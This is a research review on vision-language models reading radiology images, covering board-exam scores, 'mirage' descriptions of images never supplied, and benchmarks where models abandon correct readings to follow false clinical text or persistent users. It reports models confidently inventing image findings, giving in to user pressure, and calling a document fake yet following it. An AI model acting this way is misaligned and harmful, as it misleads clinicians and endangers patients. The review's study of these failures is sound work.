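The Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination is for doctors with at least five years of radiology training. Nearly every question has images, five possible answers and text that often describes the patient. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 233 of these questions, with and without the images. The best model, o3, answered 67% correctly from the text alone and 72% with the images added, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 327 questions with newer models.

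| Model | Questions | Text alone | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 233 | 44% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 233 | 57% | 55% |
| o3 | 233 | 67% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 327 | 72% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 327 | 70% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 327 | 74% | 85% |

The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were statistically significant, but the gain for GPT-5.1 was not. Miki and colleagues also gave the models images from a different question to test whether the content of the images mattered. On the 94 questions from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with the text alone and 65 with the wrong images, so it was clearly using what the images showed. Its score with the correct images (88%) was also higher than those of five radiologists who had just passed the examination (65% to 83%), although the radiologists had to reconstruct their answers three months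 later.

GPT-5.1 answered 19 of the 94 questions wrongly, but two radiologists rated its description of the images as poor for 34. At least 15 of its correct answers therefore came with a poor description.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied a more extreme case they call mirage reasoning, in which a model describes an image it never received and bases its answer on that description, without any sign of doubt. They tested models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images, without attaching the images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of their answers. An invented comparison in a radiology report is a similar error on a smaller scale.

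Mirage answers can also score well on benchmarks. When the team removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks tended to be the easiest to answer without images. The team then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. The wording of the questions and answer options must have contained enough clues to identify most of the right answers.

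How researchers run the text-only control also affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt mentioned that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. The Japanese studies told the models they would receive no images, so they may have underestimated how well the models could do from the text alone and overestimated the gain from the images. Giving the model the wrong images avoids this problem, but the images can mislead it and lower its score.

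A few facts about the patient can determine what a model reports, even when it has no image. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked newer models to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray that he had not attached, using a prompt that wrongly listed one attachment. He ran each version of the prompt 100 times. When the prompt described a 32-year-old Black man or a Black woman of the same age, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of runs for each. For a white man of that age, its most common diagnosis was pneumothorax (54%). With no description of the patient, it named a disease in only 11% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43% of runs for the young Black man and 13% for the young Black woman, and otherwise declined to give a diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

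Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, as Vohra points out, so the models may partly be applying a real difference in risk. This difference would be a reasonable starting point for a diagnosis, but it isn't a finding on an X-ray.

Some mirages are hard to catch because the written explanation contradicts the recorded diagnosis. When Vohra asked about a "skin mole" on a 65-year-old white man without providing an image, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. In 62 of those, it acknowledged in its explanation that there was no image, but hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would still record a suspected melanoma. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined every time.

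### Testing whether the history improves image reading

Models can write detailed descriptions of images that don't exist, and these mirages make it harder to show that a history improves image reading. If a model given the note "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia" correctly reports consolidation, it may have seen the consolidation or inferred it from the note. A detailed description isn't evidence for either explanation.

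A better test keeps the text the same and changes the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about abnormalities, they replaced the film with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right. A model that read every film correctly would have changed all of them.

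LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. This supports the suspicion that the indication changed how often LLaVA-Med named each condition without improving its reading of the image. Good readers can still get useful information from the images, since two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases. The models scored between 50% and 73% on the same set.

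The same method would work for clinical history. If researchers replaced the feverish man's film with a clear one and kept his request, a model that still reported consolidation must have taken it from the request. They could also check whether the history helps a model locate an abnormality that the history doesn't mention. If it did, that would be better evidence of improved image reading than a higher diagnostic score.

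Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. They prove that ignoring the image raises the lowest possible loss by the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. Missing clinical context similarly raises the lowest loss an image-only model can reach. If a model can usually infer the answer from the question, training barely penalises it for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples of missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

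Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer each question when given its correct image, and to decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated image. Across 15 tests of ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Blank images no longer produced any, and the remaining mirages came mostly from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made models refuse some questions they should have answered. One model, which the team trained four times, wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions with the correct image, depending on the training run.

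## Tests with wrong or irrelevant clinical information

Patient records contain mistakes, out-of-date reports and occasionally another patient's notes, and hospital software can pass any of these to a model without a person checking them. To measure the effect, researchers keep the image the same and give the model false or irrelevant text. Elmore's team found that false histories mislead radiologists, so models are likely to be affected too.

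### The MC-CXR benchmark

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) is the most carefully controlled of these tests. It uses 240 chest X-rays from 233 patients in MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and picked a plausible but false alternative that was absent from the patient's report. Ten vision-language models then chose the main finding from a list of 11 abnormalities and "no finding".

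Each model received the film alone and then with one piece of context at a time: the indication, an earlier report, a draft note about the current film, an earlier film, or an arrow drawn on the current film. Every kind of context had a true version and a misleading one. For the misleading texts, the radiologist rewrote the true ones to suggest the false alternative, keeping details such as side and severity. The misleading earlier film came from a different patient who had the false condition, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the real finding.

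Suppose a film shows edema and the false alternative is pneumonia. The misleading draft note might then read "mild pneumonia at both lung bases" where the true one had "mild edema". If the model didn't answer "edema" from the film alone, the case drops out of the calculation. If it did, and it still answers "edema" after reading the false note, it has resisted. An answer of "atelectasis" counts as a switch to a wrong answer, and an answer of "pneumonia" counts as a switch in the direction of the text. Two rates summarise the results:

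switch-to-wrong rate = right answers that became wrong / answers that were right from the film alone

context-aligned error rate = switches to the condition the context suggests / all switches to a wrong answer

GPT-5.5 named the right finding on 73 of the 240 films. In a repeat run with the misleading draft notes, it switched to a wrong answer on 56 of those 73 (76.7%). In the main run, 87.5% of its switches went to the condition in the note. At that rate, 49 of the 56 wrong answers would have named the condition in the note.

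The table gives averages over all ten models. Models also changed some correct answers when the context was true, so the first column is the baseline for the second.

| Context added | Switch-to-wrong rate, true version | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading version | Misleading version: share of switches to the suggested condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
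| Draft note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Scores were 14 points lower with a misleading indication than with a true one. The gap was 33 points for earlier reports and 65 points for draft notes. This order makes sense because an indication raises a possibility, while a draft note states a conclusion about the film being read. Lee and colleagues did not vary the tone or authority of the texts separately, so they can't say which feature makes a draft note so persuasive.

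Across all models and sources, 713 of the 956 switches caused by misleading text (74.6%) went to the condition the text suggested. For misleading images, the figure was 78 of 443 (17.6%). Choosing at random among the 11 wrong options would give about 9%. The gap between text and images appeared in every model and is the benchmark's main result.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference between text and images, though. A false note names pneumonia, but another patient's film suggests it only to a model that can recognise pneumonia on the film, and the ten models recognised the right finding on only about 24% of films. Even a model that relied entirely on the wrong film would therefore seldom name the suggested condition. An arrow doesn't indicate any specific condition. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their misleading images may have been weaker cues than their misleading texts.

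### What the benchmark can't settle

Each kind of text can raise or lower GPT-5.5's accuracy. From the film alone, the model scored 30.4% across all 240 films.

| Text added to the film | Accuracy, true version | Accuracy, misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| Earlier report | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| Draft note | 70.8% | 10.8% |

The true draft note contains the answer, because the radiologist prepared it from the report on the same film. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 still got 29% of those cases wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably defensible, because the options overlap: pneumonia usually appears on a film as a consolidation, which is also a lung opacity.

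The low accuracy from the film alone is a bigger problem. It ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing among 12 options would average 8.3%. Llama 3.2 had the lowest accuracy, with 20 films right, the number expected from guessing. A lucky guess tends to change whenever the prompt changes, so some of the switches probably have little to do with the content of the added text. This would also help explain why true context led models to abandon so many right answers. When Lee and colleagues kept only the models with at least 20% accuracy, the gap between text and images was still 56 points, so luck doesn't explain the main result. But each model's switch rates are based on only 20 to 86 films, with a single run per film, so differences between individual models mean little.

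The models also had to answer with one letter, and the team ran the commercial models with minimal reasoning. The format gave the models no way to abstain or to report a conflict between the text and the image. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" in a draft but sees edema on the film can note the disagreement or phone the ward. A model writing a full report might handle the conflict better, or might produce a fluent report that obscures it.

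One radiologist prepared all the cases. A second radiologist checked 51 of them and agreed that every rewritten indication and earlier report suggested the false condition, but clearly endorsed that condition as plausible in only 31.

### Text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis

In their normal-or-abnormal test, Restrepo and colleagues also replaced either the text or the film with that of a patient with the opposite label. In every column below, an answer is correct if it matches the original patient's label.

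| Model | Original film and text | Text swapped | Film swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen-2 VL | 81% | 20% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% |

The high scores in the last column are misleading because the film now shows the opposite of the answer counted as correct. When scored against the film it was given, GPT-5 was right only 18% of the time in both swapped conditions. Its answers usually matched the text and contradicted the film.

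These results are consistent with GPT-5 ignoring the film almost entirely. It scored 83% from the text alone. If it had followed only the text, it should have scored about 83% with the correct text and 17% with the text of a patient with the opposite label. Its actual scores were 83% and 18%.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 65 points from 83% when the text changed, so at least 78% of its right answers became wrong. Restrepo and colleagues report a lower flip rate of 62%, apparently because they divided by all the cases rather than only those the model first got right. Neither figure is comparable with the switch-to-wrong rates in MC-CXR, which start from answers given without any text.

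Restrepo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this text was the indication or the report. An earlier version of the work, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), used the same archive and swaps and is clearer on this point. In that version, the team put the radiology reports into the prompt after removing uncertain labels.

The text in the swap test also probably included at least some of the radiologist's findings, not only an indication. GPT-5 reached 83% accuracy from that text. This falls between the accuracies that correspond to the AUCs in Shahid and Iqbal's experiment, which on a balanced set are roughly 68% for the indication alone and roughly 92% for the findings and impression together. The comparison is loose because Shahid and Iqbal used a different archive and predicted five separate conditions.

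If so, the experiment gave the model a radiologist's reading of someone else's film. Preferring that reading is sensible for a model that gets 67% right from the film alone, as long as the reading usually belongs to the right patient. The result is still a serious warning for any system that feeds reports to a model, since a misfiled report would determine the answer almost regardless of the film. But it doesn't show that an indication such as "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia" can override a clear film. MC-CXR is better evidence on that question, and there the indication did the least harm of the three kinds of text.

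A model's confidence may not reveal these errors. In the 2025 version, which tested six open models, Restrepo and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its answers with how often those answers were right. The probabilities matched accuracy less well after a text swap, and many wrong answers had high probabilities. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a radiologist would miss these errors.

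*MEDSYN* (2026) looked for a cause inside the models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input feeds into a model's calculations. Coherent clinical text drew attention away from the image, and removing or scrambling the text reduced this effect. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the finding is consistent with the results of the swaps.

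### Old reports, unrelated reports and true distractions

Text does not have to be about the wrong patient to mislead. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports to each case, including reports of a brain MRI, a wrist ultrasound and a knee X-ray.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier reports | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
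| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |

The two strongest models were barely affected. Fewer than 3% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong however many reports the team added, and about 1% of Gemini's did. MedGemma 1.5 lost 14 points despite its medical training.

One of the five added reports described an earlier chest X-ray and was deliberately written to contradict the current one, normal when the current film was abnormal and abnormal when it was normal. The weaker models may have been picking up this false hint as well as losing track of a long prompt. GPT-5 may have stayed steady because the current patient's text was still in the prompt, and that text had determined nearly all of its answers in the swap test. The test did not examine whether GPT-5 would ignore old reports if it had only the film to go on.

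An accurate history can still mislead an AI model. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* included four patients with bone tumours and a brief history of injury. The four AI set-ups tested almost always ranked a fracture or another injury as the most likely diagnosis. One patient was a 15-year-old boy with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, whose MRI showed a soft-tissue mass almost 13 cm long. The tumour had weakened the bone, which then fractured, so the history was true and the top diagnosis was partly right, but that diagnosis would still have sent him to the wrong specialist. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens.

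A single sentence about the setting can also change accuracy. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz. Telling the model that these were quiz cases raised its accuracy from 64.9% to 70.2%, while presenting them as primary care cases lowered it significantly. Rare diseases are more common in quizzes than in primary care, so the model was adjusting its starting odds roughly in line with Bayes' rule. The primary care description lowered accuracy because it was false.

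### Is the text worth the risk?

These results support two different conclusions. Restrepo and colleagues lean towards the view that clinical text is dangerous, because models change correct readings of a film to fit it. They ask for safeguards that force models to base their answers on the image and filter out irrelevant history. Lee and colleagues argue that models need to learn when to rely on the text. They point out that a model that ignored all context would pass every test with misleading context but gain nothing from accurate context.

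The disagreement depends partly on how often the text is wrong. In MC-CXR, a true indication added 6.7 points to GPT-5.5's accuracy and a misleading one subtracted 2.5. If a share *w* of indications were misleading, the average gain would be roughly 6.7 × (1 − *w*) − 2.5 × *w*, which stays positive until *w* reaches about 73%. For earlier reports, the gain was 10.8 points and the loss 15.0, so the break-even share is about 42%. Real error rates are presumably far lower. In Leslie, Jones and Goddard's CT experiment, five of 50 requests contained incorrect information. If one indication in ten were misleading, GPT-5.5 would average 36.2% with indications, against 30.4% without.

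By this measure the indication is useful, but the gain from a true indication is only 16 films out of 240. MedGemma 1.5 and InternVL3 scored slightly lower with the true indication than with the film alone.

The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful, which favours using the text. An error that follows a misleading indication tends to agree with what the referring doctor already believes, so it is less likely than a random error to surprise the doctor and prompt a second look. If most errors from misleading text agree with that text, as they did in MC-CXR, a hospital has good reason to require a much larger average gain before it accepts them.

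The harm also depends on how well the model reads films. Deferring to a radiologist's earlier report usually makes sense for a model that is right on 30% of films, but not for one that is right on 90%. NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small model built for chest X-rays, read images most accurately in MC-CXR (35.8%). With misleading draft notes it fell to 20.4%, still the highest score of the ten. Better image reading therefore probably gives some protection, though MedGemma 1.5, the second most accurate, fell to 12.1%.

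There is also evidence that a correct history can improve how a model describes a film, and models told to distrust text would lose this benefit. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Claude Opus 4.7 described the film with lung metastases as showing hazy, patchy opacities when it had no history. Once it had the history of a tumour treated with chemotherapy, it correctly described multiple nodules of varying sizes. If the history were wrong, the same suggestibility would presumably lead it to report nodules on a film that had none.

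### Telling the model to trust the image

The cheapest safeguard is an instruction. Lee and colleagues tried two on the 73 films that GPT-5.5 had read correctly:

| Instruction | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading earlier report | Switch-to-wrong rate, misleading draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image if the context disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

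The first instruction made no clear difference. The second, which mentions a possible conflict, almost halved the switches from draft notes. GPT-5.5 still followed the false note, or made some other error, on 30 of 73 films it could read correctly without help.

GPT-5.5 read these 73 films correctly on its own, so an instruction to trust the image was bound to look good on them. It misread the other 167, and there the same instruction could make it lose a right answer that a true report would have supplied. The team did not rerun the true contexts with the new instructions, so the net effect is unknown. Restrepo and colleagues also told their models to prioritize the image over the report, and found no meaningful change.

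A model can be told to look at the image first, much as radiologists are advised to read the film before the notes. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested a version of this on photographs of the retina. A small eye-disease model, FundusExpert-1B, had to say whether each of 100 images showed bleeding or drusen (yellow deposits). It was right 58% of the time from the plain image and 75% when an outline marked the abnormality. Adding a sentence that named the wrong condition lowered this to 46%. When the prompt also told the model to describe the visible lesions step by step before answering, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model recognised only 4 of the 50 cases of bleeding.

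Park and Park suggest that the model wrote a description to fit the false claim. The claim was already in the prompt when the model began describing, so a stricter test would have the model finish its description before it received any text, like a radiologist who reads the images before opening the notes. Their experiment doesn't test that, and results from a one-billion-parameter model may not apply to larger ones.

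### Warning the model that the text may be false

A model can describe a document as false and still give the answer the document supports. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten messages. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription with the wrong diagnosis. Overall, the models changed 80% of their correct answers, usually at the first or second message.

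The fake prescription had opposite effects on different models. With one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 90% of its right answers when the prescription was included and 46% without it. With another script, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 51% with the prescription and 78% without it, apparently because the prescription made it look at the scan again. When the user argued for a wrong answer that Qwen3-VL-8B had already given, the model switched to the right one in 70% of cases with the prescription and 47% without it.

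In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription in its reply and kept its correct answer. In 40% of these, it later switched to the wrong answer. One reply from Qwen3-VL-8B called the diagnosis on the prescription a fictional placeholder and noted that the scan clearly showed both kidneys, but still gave the prescription's answer. An explanation in a report for setting aside a doubtful history is therefore weak evidence that the history had no influence.

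The team also tested a statement in the instructions that all the documents were synthetic and no real patient was involved. This lowered the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B gave in to a user's unsupported claims from 78% to 47%, but raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in to the prescription from 89% to almost 100%. A warning tuned on one model could make another worse. These conversations test persistent pressure from a user more than a wrong line on a request form, so the exact rates don't carry over to report writing.

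### Filtering the text or training the model to weigh it

Another approach is to remove unreliable text before the model uses it. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes filtering claims out of the prompt and then requiring the model to cite visual evidence before it answers. *TALON* (2026), a report-writing system, compares each earlier study with the current examination and scores its relevance before combining the studies. Relevance scoring should work well when a patient with a cough has an earlier knee X-ray, but less well when an earlier report on the same chest is false, because that report would look highly relevant.

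The CCD method of Zhang and colleagues aims to reduce both missed and invented findings without retraining the model. It adds labels from an image classifier to the prompt and uses the classifier's probabilities to adjust the model's choice of each next word. It raised RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR by up to 17%, but this result doesn't show how well the method works when the prompt contains deliberately false text. Its protection against errors is also limited by the accuracy of the classifier.

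Training a model to combine the image and the text is the most ambitious option, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. *CheXFuse* (2026) combines a chest X-ray with masked report text to decide whether the patient is normal. Its developers trained it three times and looked at the 38 test cases in which an image-only model and a text-only model disagreed every time. The combined model was right in 37 of them, the same 37 in which the text-only model was right. In the remaining case the image-only model was right, and the combined model followed the text. Always following the text would have given the same result, so these cases can't show that the combined model had learned when to disregard it.

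Both a proper test and the training would need cases in which the clinical text is wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* did this for images by pairing questions with the wrong film and training models to refuse, and a similar experiment could pair films with false indications. If half of the training histories were false, the model would learn to discount histories far more than it should in a hospital where one in ten is wrong.

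## What clinical information reaches report-writing systems in hospitals

Whether to give a model clinical text depends on how complete and accurate that text is in practice. Most audits of imaging requests measure completeness, and few check accuracy.

### What referrers leave out

*Assessing Completeness of Clinical Histories Accompanying Imaging Orders* (Larson, 2025) used a language model to grade 48,942 histories that clinicians in Stanford's emergency department wrote when ordering X-rays, ultrasound, CT or MRI between August 2020 and May 2022. The model checked for five elements: what was wrong, where, since when, the relevant past history, and the clinician's concern or question. Only 26.2% of the histories had all five.

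| Element | X-ray | Ultrasound | CT | MRI | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 90.3% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Where | 75.3% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Clinician's concern | 61.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 68.0% |
| Past history | 43.5% | 62.0% | 55.5% | 66.7% | 49.8% |
| Since when | 40.1% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 48.5% |

X-ray orders were the least complete, and most report-writing models interpret X-rays. Nearly four in ten X-ray orders included no concern or question for the report to address.

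The five-element standard is stricter than Stanford's order form, which prompts clinicians for only four of the elements. The form's sample entry, "2 days RLQ pain, concern for appendicitis" (RLQ is the right lower quadrant of the abdomen), would count as incomplete because it has no past history. On the four elements the form asks for, 33.6% of histories were complete. The feverish man's "fever and cough, rule out pneumonia" would also be incomplete, and its omission of last week's chest drain is more serious.

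The model's grades seem reasonably sound. On 300 orders that two radiologists also graded, the model found each element slightly less often than they did, so the true rates may be a little higher. The sampling is less clear. Larson's team describes taking one X-ray order and one order for another type of scan from each clinician, but a sample of this size would then need at least 25,000 clinicians in one emergency department. Some clinicians probably contributed many more than two orders.

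Stanford may also do better than most hospitals. In *AI Can Help Determine the Completeness of Clinical Histories*, one of the researchers told the RSNA Daily Bulletin that the result probably reflected an earlier project to improve requests there. For *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues (2025) checked 400 requests for ultrasound, CT and MRI in Marrakech against eight criteria. Although 82% met at least six, only 67% gave the purpose of the examination and 35% mentioned earlier imaging. *Improving Radiology Request Form Compliance* reports that 98% of forms at a Sudanese hospital had the patient's name but only 25% complied with the standard overall. Each audit used its own criteria, so the rates can't be used to rank the hospitals.

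Health Imaging's *How one health system improved the quality of patient imaging history* describes a project that raised the share of requests with complete histories, judged on four elements, from 16% to 52% and sustained the gain for 18 months. The average history grew from 45 characters to 75, but almost half of the requests remained incomplete.

None of these figures measures how often requests are wrong. A 2018 study by Lacson's team, included in Castillo and colleagues' review, came closer. Four readers compared the requests for 315 spine MRI and abdominal CT examinations with the referring clinicians' notes. In 135 cases (43%), they judged that an incomplete or inaccurate request could affect the interpretation of the scan. That figure combines omissions with errors, and it reflects only possible harm, because the readers did not show that any report was worse. Leslie, Jones and Goddard's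 figure of five in 50 measures outright errors more directly, but it comes from a very small sample.

### Asking the patient or searching the record

A department can fill some gaps in the clinical information by asking the patient. Castillo and colleagues describe two studies that tried this. In Maizlin and Somers's 2019 study, the staff who took the images asked patients about their symptoms and when they began, and radiologists rated the answers as important in 173 of 250 examinations. Doshi's team gave 100 patients with abdominal pain a questionnaire before two radiologists reread their CT scans. The answers helped one radiologist identify the cause of the pain in seven more cases and the other in four more.

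Language models can also help fill in missing history, because much of it is already in the patient's record. Hallinan, Leow and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model*, tested this on 608 outpatient MRI requests at a Singapore hospital. The researchers selected each patient's latest relevant clinic entry and any pertinent imaging reports by hand. Claude 3.5, running on a private service, combined these with the original request into a fuller one. It also proposed which body part to scan, and a fixed set of rules used its summary to decide whether the patient needed contrast.

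Two senior radiologists graded the original and enriched requests without knowing which was which. One rated 20.4% of the originals and 0.7% of the enriched requests as limited or deficient, while the other rated 4.1% and 0% that way. The model's requests were clearly fuller, but the radiologists disagreed about how many of the originals were inadequate. Seven of the spine requests the model improved had left out earlier spinal surgery.

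The system chose the right scan in 93.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% and 92.1% for two general radiologists who had the same notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hallinan and colleagues found no invented details that could change the choice of scan, but they looked for them in cases where the system or a general radiologist had disagreed with the reference choice. This check could have missed an invented operation that left the choice of scan unchanged but still misled whoever wrote the report. The study also excluded 27 examinations with incomplete records, and a person had to find the right note. An automatic system would have to do that itself, for patients with years of notes.

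Serapio, Chen and colleagues, in *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, compared indications from several sources for 241 examinations at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty radiologists scored indications written by the referring clinician, by a radiologist and by two language models working from clinical notes. They ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version most useful for interpreting the scan in 45% of ratings, more often than any other. It got the top mark for factual accuracy in 68% of ratings, significantly better than the referring clinicians' indications. Comprehensiveness had the strongest influence on the overall rankings, so the radiologists may have rewarded coverage more than correctness. A Toronto study of cancer imaging, reported in AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs help improve oncologic imaging interpretation*, also found that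 radiologists preferred histories written by a language model.

In all three studies, radiologists judged the text of the request. None of the results shows that they, or a report-writing model, read the scan more accurately with that text. Larson also argues that a request contains the clinician's own view of what matters and a specific question, which the record often lacks. For example, a model can find a record of last week's chest drain in the notes, but it can only guess that the surgeon is worried about pneumothorax unless someone wrote that down.

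### The inputs of one drafting tool

Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, uses a model that drafts reports for X-rays of every part of the body. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, give a detailed account of what it receives:

| Type of context | Input |
|---|---|
| Current examination | All views |
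| Technique | Name of the procedure |
| Indication | Reason for the examination, from the order |
| Earlier images | Latest earlier X-ray of the same body part |
| Comparison | Name of that examination and the approximate time since |
| Earlier reports, clinical notes, laboratory results | None |

The tool also receives a radiologist's name. In training, this was the radiologist who read the film, so the model could learn individual styles. In live use, the hospital supplies one standard name for chest X-rays and another for everything else, to keep the format of the drafts uniform.

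Several of these choices avoid problems in the research archives. The reason for the examination comes from the order, so it can't contain hints from the finished report, as indications extracted from archived reports can. Software picks the earlier film, so the choice doesn't reveal which comparison the radiologist made. The earlier film is always on the left of the combined image and the current one on the right, which marks their order. The model was also trained on about 4.2 million examinations with the same kinds of input that it receives in the hospital.

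The tool still receives much less information than the radiologist has. If an order says only "cough", that is the only clinical information available for the draft, and if the order gives no reason, the field reads "Unspecified". The model doesn't receive a CT scan from the previous day.

Some information also arrives too late, because a draft that is ready seconds after the X-ray can use only what staff have entered by then. Northwestern tested a second system that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces and used more of the record to exclude patients in whom one was likely, such as those recently in a surgical unit. In a test that ran in the background without alerting anyone, the system flagged 78 of 97,651 examinations, and radiologists phoned the ward about 30 of those. Six of the 30 should have been excluded under the system's own rules, but the patient's location or earlier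 reports had not yet reached the record when the software checked.

Huang and colleagues report that removing the text prompt made the model substantially worse. They ran that test on MIMIC-CXR, where, by their description, the history field read "None" for every patient and the procedure was always "XR CHEST". Only the time since the last film differed between patients' prompts. The result therefore supports telling a model about the earlier examination, but it doesn't show whether giving the reason for the scan helps.

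### Drafts in live use

Between November 2023 and April 2024, Northwestern radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 examinations. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number of earlier examinations that the same radiologists had read unaided. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, although seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with the drafts. Radiologists made about three word edits for every ten words in the median chest draft, and about six in the median draft for other body parts.

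Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the finished reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in clinical accuracy, and errors involving context, extraneous content or omissions were no more common in the reports written with drafts. Because a radiologist had already corrected the drafts, these results don't show how often the model itself got the context wrong. It may have made such an error in one published example, where the draft and the final report disagree on whether a patient's pulmonary edema had improved or was unchanged, even though the model had the earlier film.

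A second live study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, has a better comparison because two junior radiologists reported each patient's images separately, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports that began as AI drafts had a higher average quality score (4.36 against 4.12). A senior radiologist finalised the reports before release.

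Both live studies measure the effect of having a draft at all, and neither compares drafts written with the clinical history against drafts written without it. Northwestern's logs could offer a rough comparison between orders with and without a stated reason, but the two groups would contain different patients, as in the MAIRA-1 comparison. Randomly blanking the reason field for some examinations, with radiologists editing every draft as usual, would give a cleaner comparison.

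### What radiologists find wrong with generated reports

Reviews of unedited reports are more informative about a model's own errors. Xiang and colleagues had three radiologists assess their model's reports on 135 hospital cases, chosen to cover 14 kinds of observation. The radiologists judged 60.7% completely correct and 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. Another 5.9% mixed correct findings with errors or important omissions, and 4.4% contained nothing correct. One radiologist judged each report first and the other two reviewed that judgement, so the three opinions were not independent. The errors included a pacemaker described as a defibrillator and lung opacities in the wrong distribution, neither of which a better history would obviously have prevented.

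*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results for its own model, which receives chest X-rays and the clinical history but no earlier film. A radiologist graded 100 of the model's reports on MIMIC-CXR cases by the risk that their errors posed to the patient. The second column leaves out errors about tubes, lines and other devices. Reports with both kinds of risk also count in the first two rows.

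| Risk to the patient | All errors | Without device errors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 48 | 36 |
| Long-term | 35 | 30 |
| Both | 17 | 16 |
| None | 34 | 50 |

Two thirds of the reports carried some risk, and in about a quarter of those the only problem involved a device. The grading is rough, because a second radiologist put only 55% of the reports in the same category.

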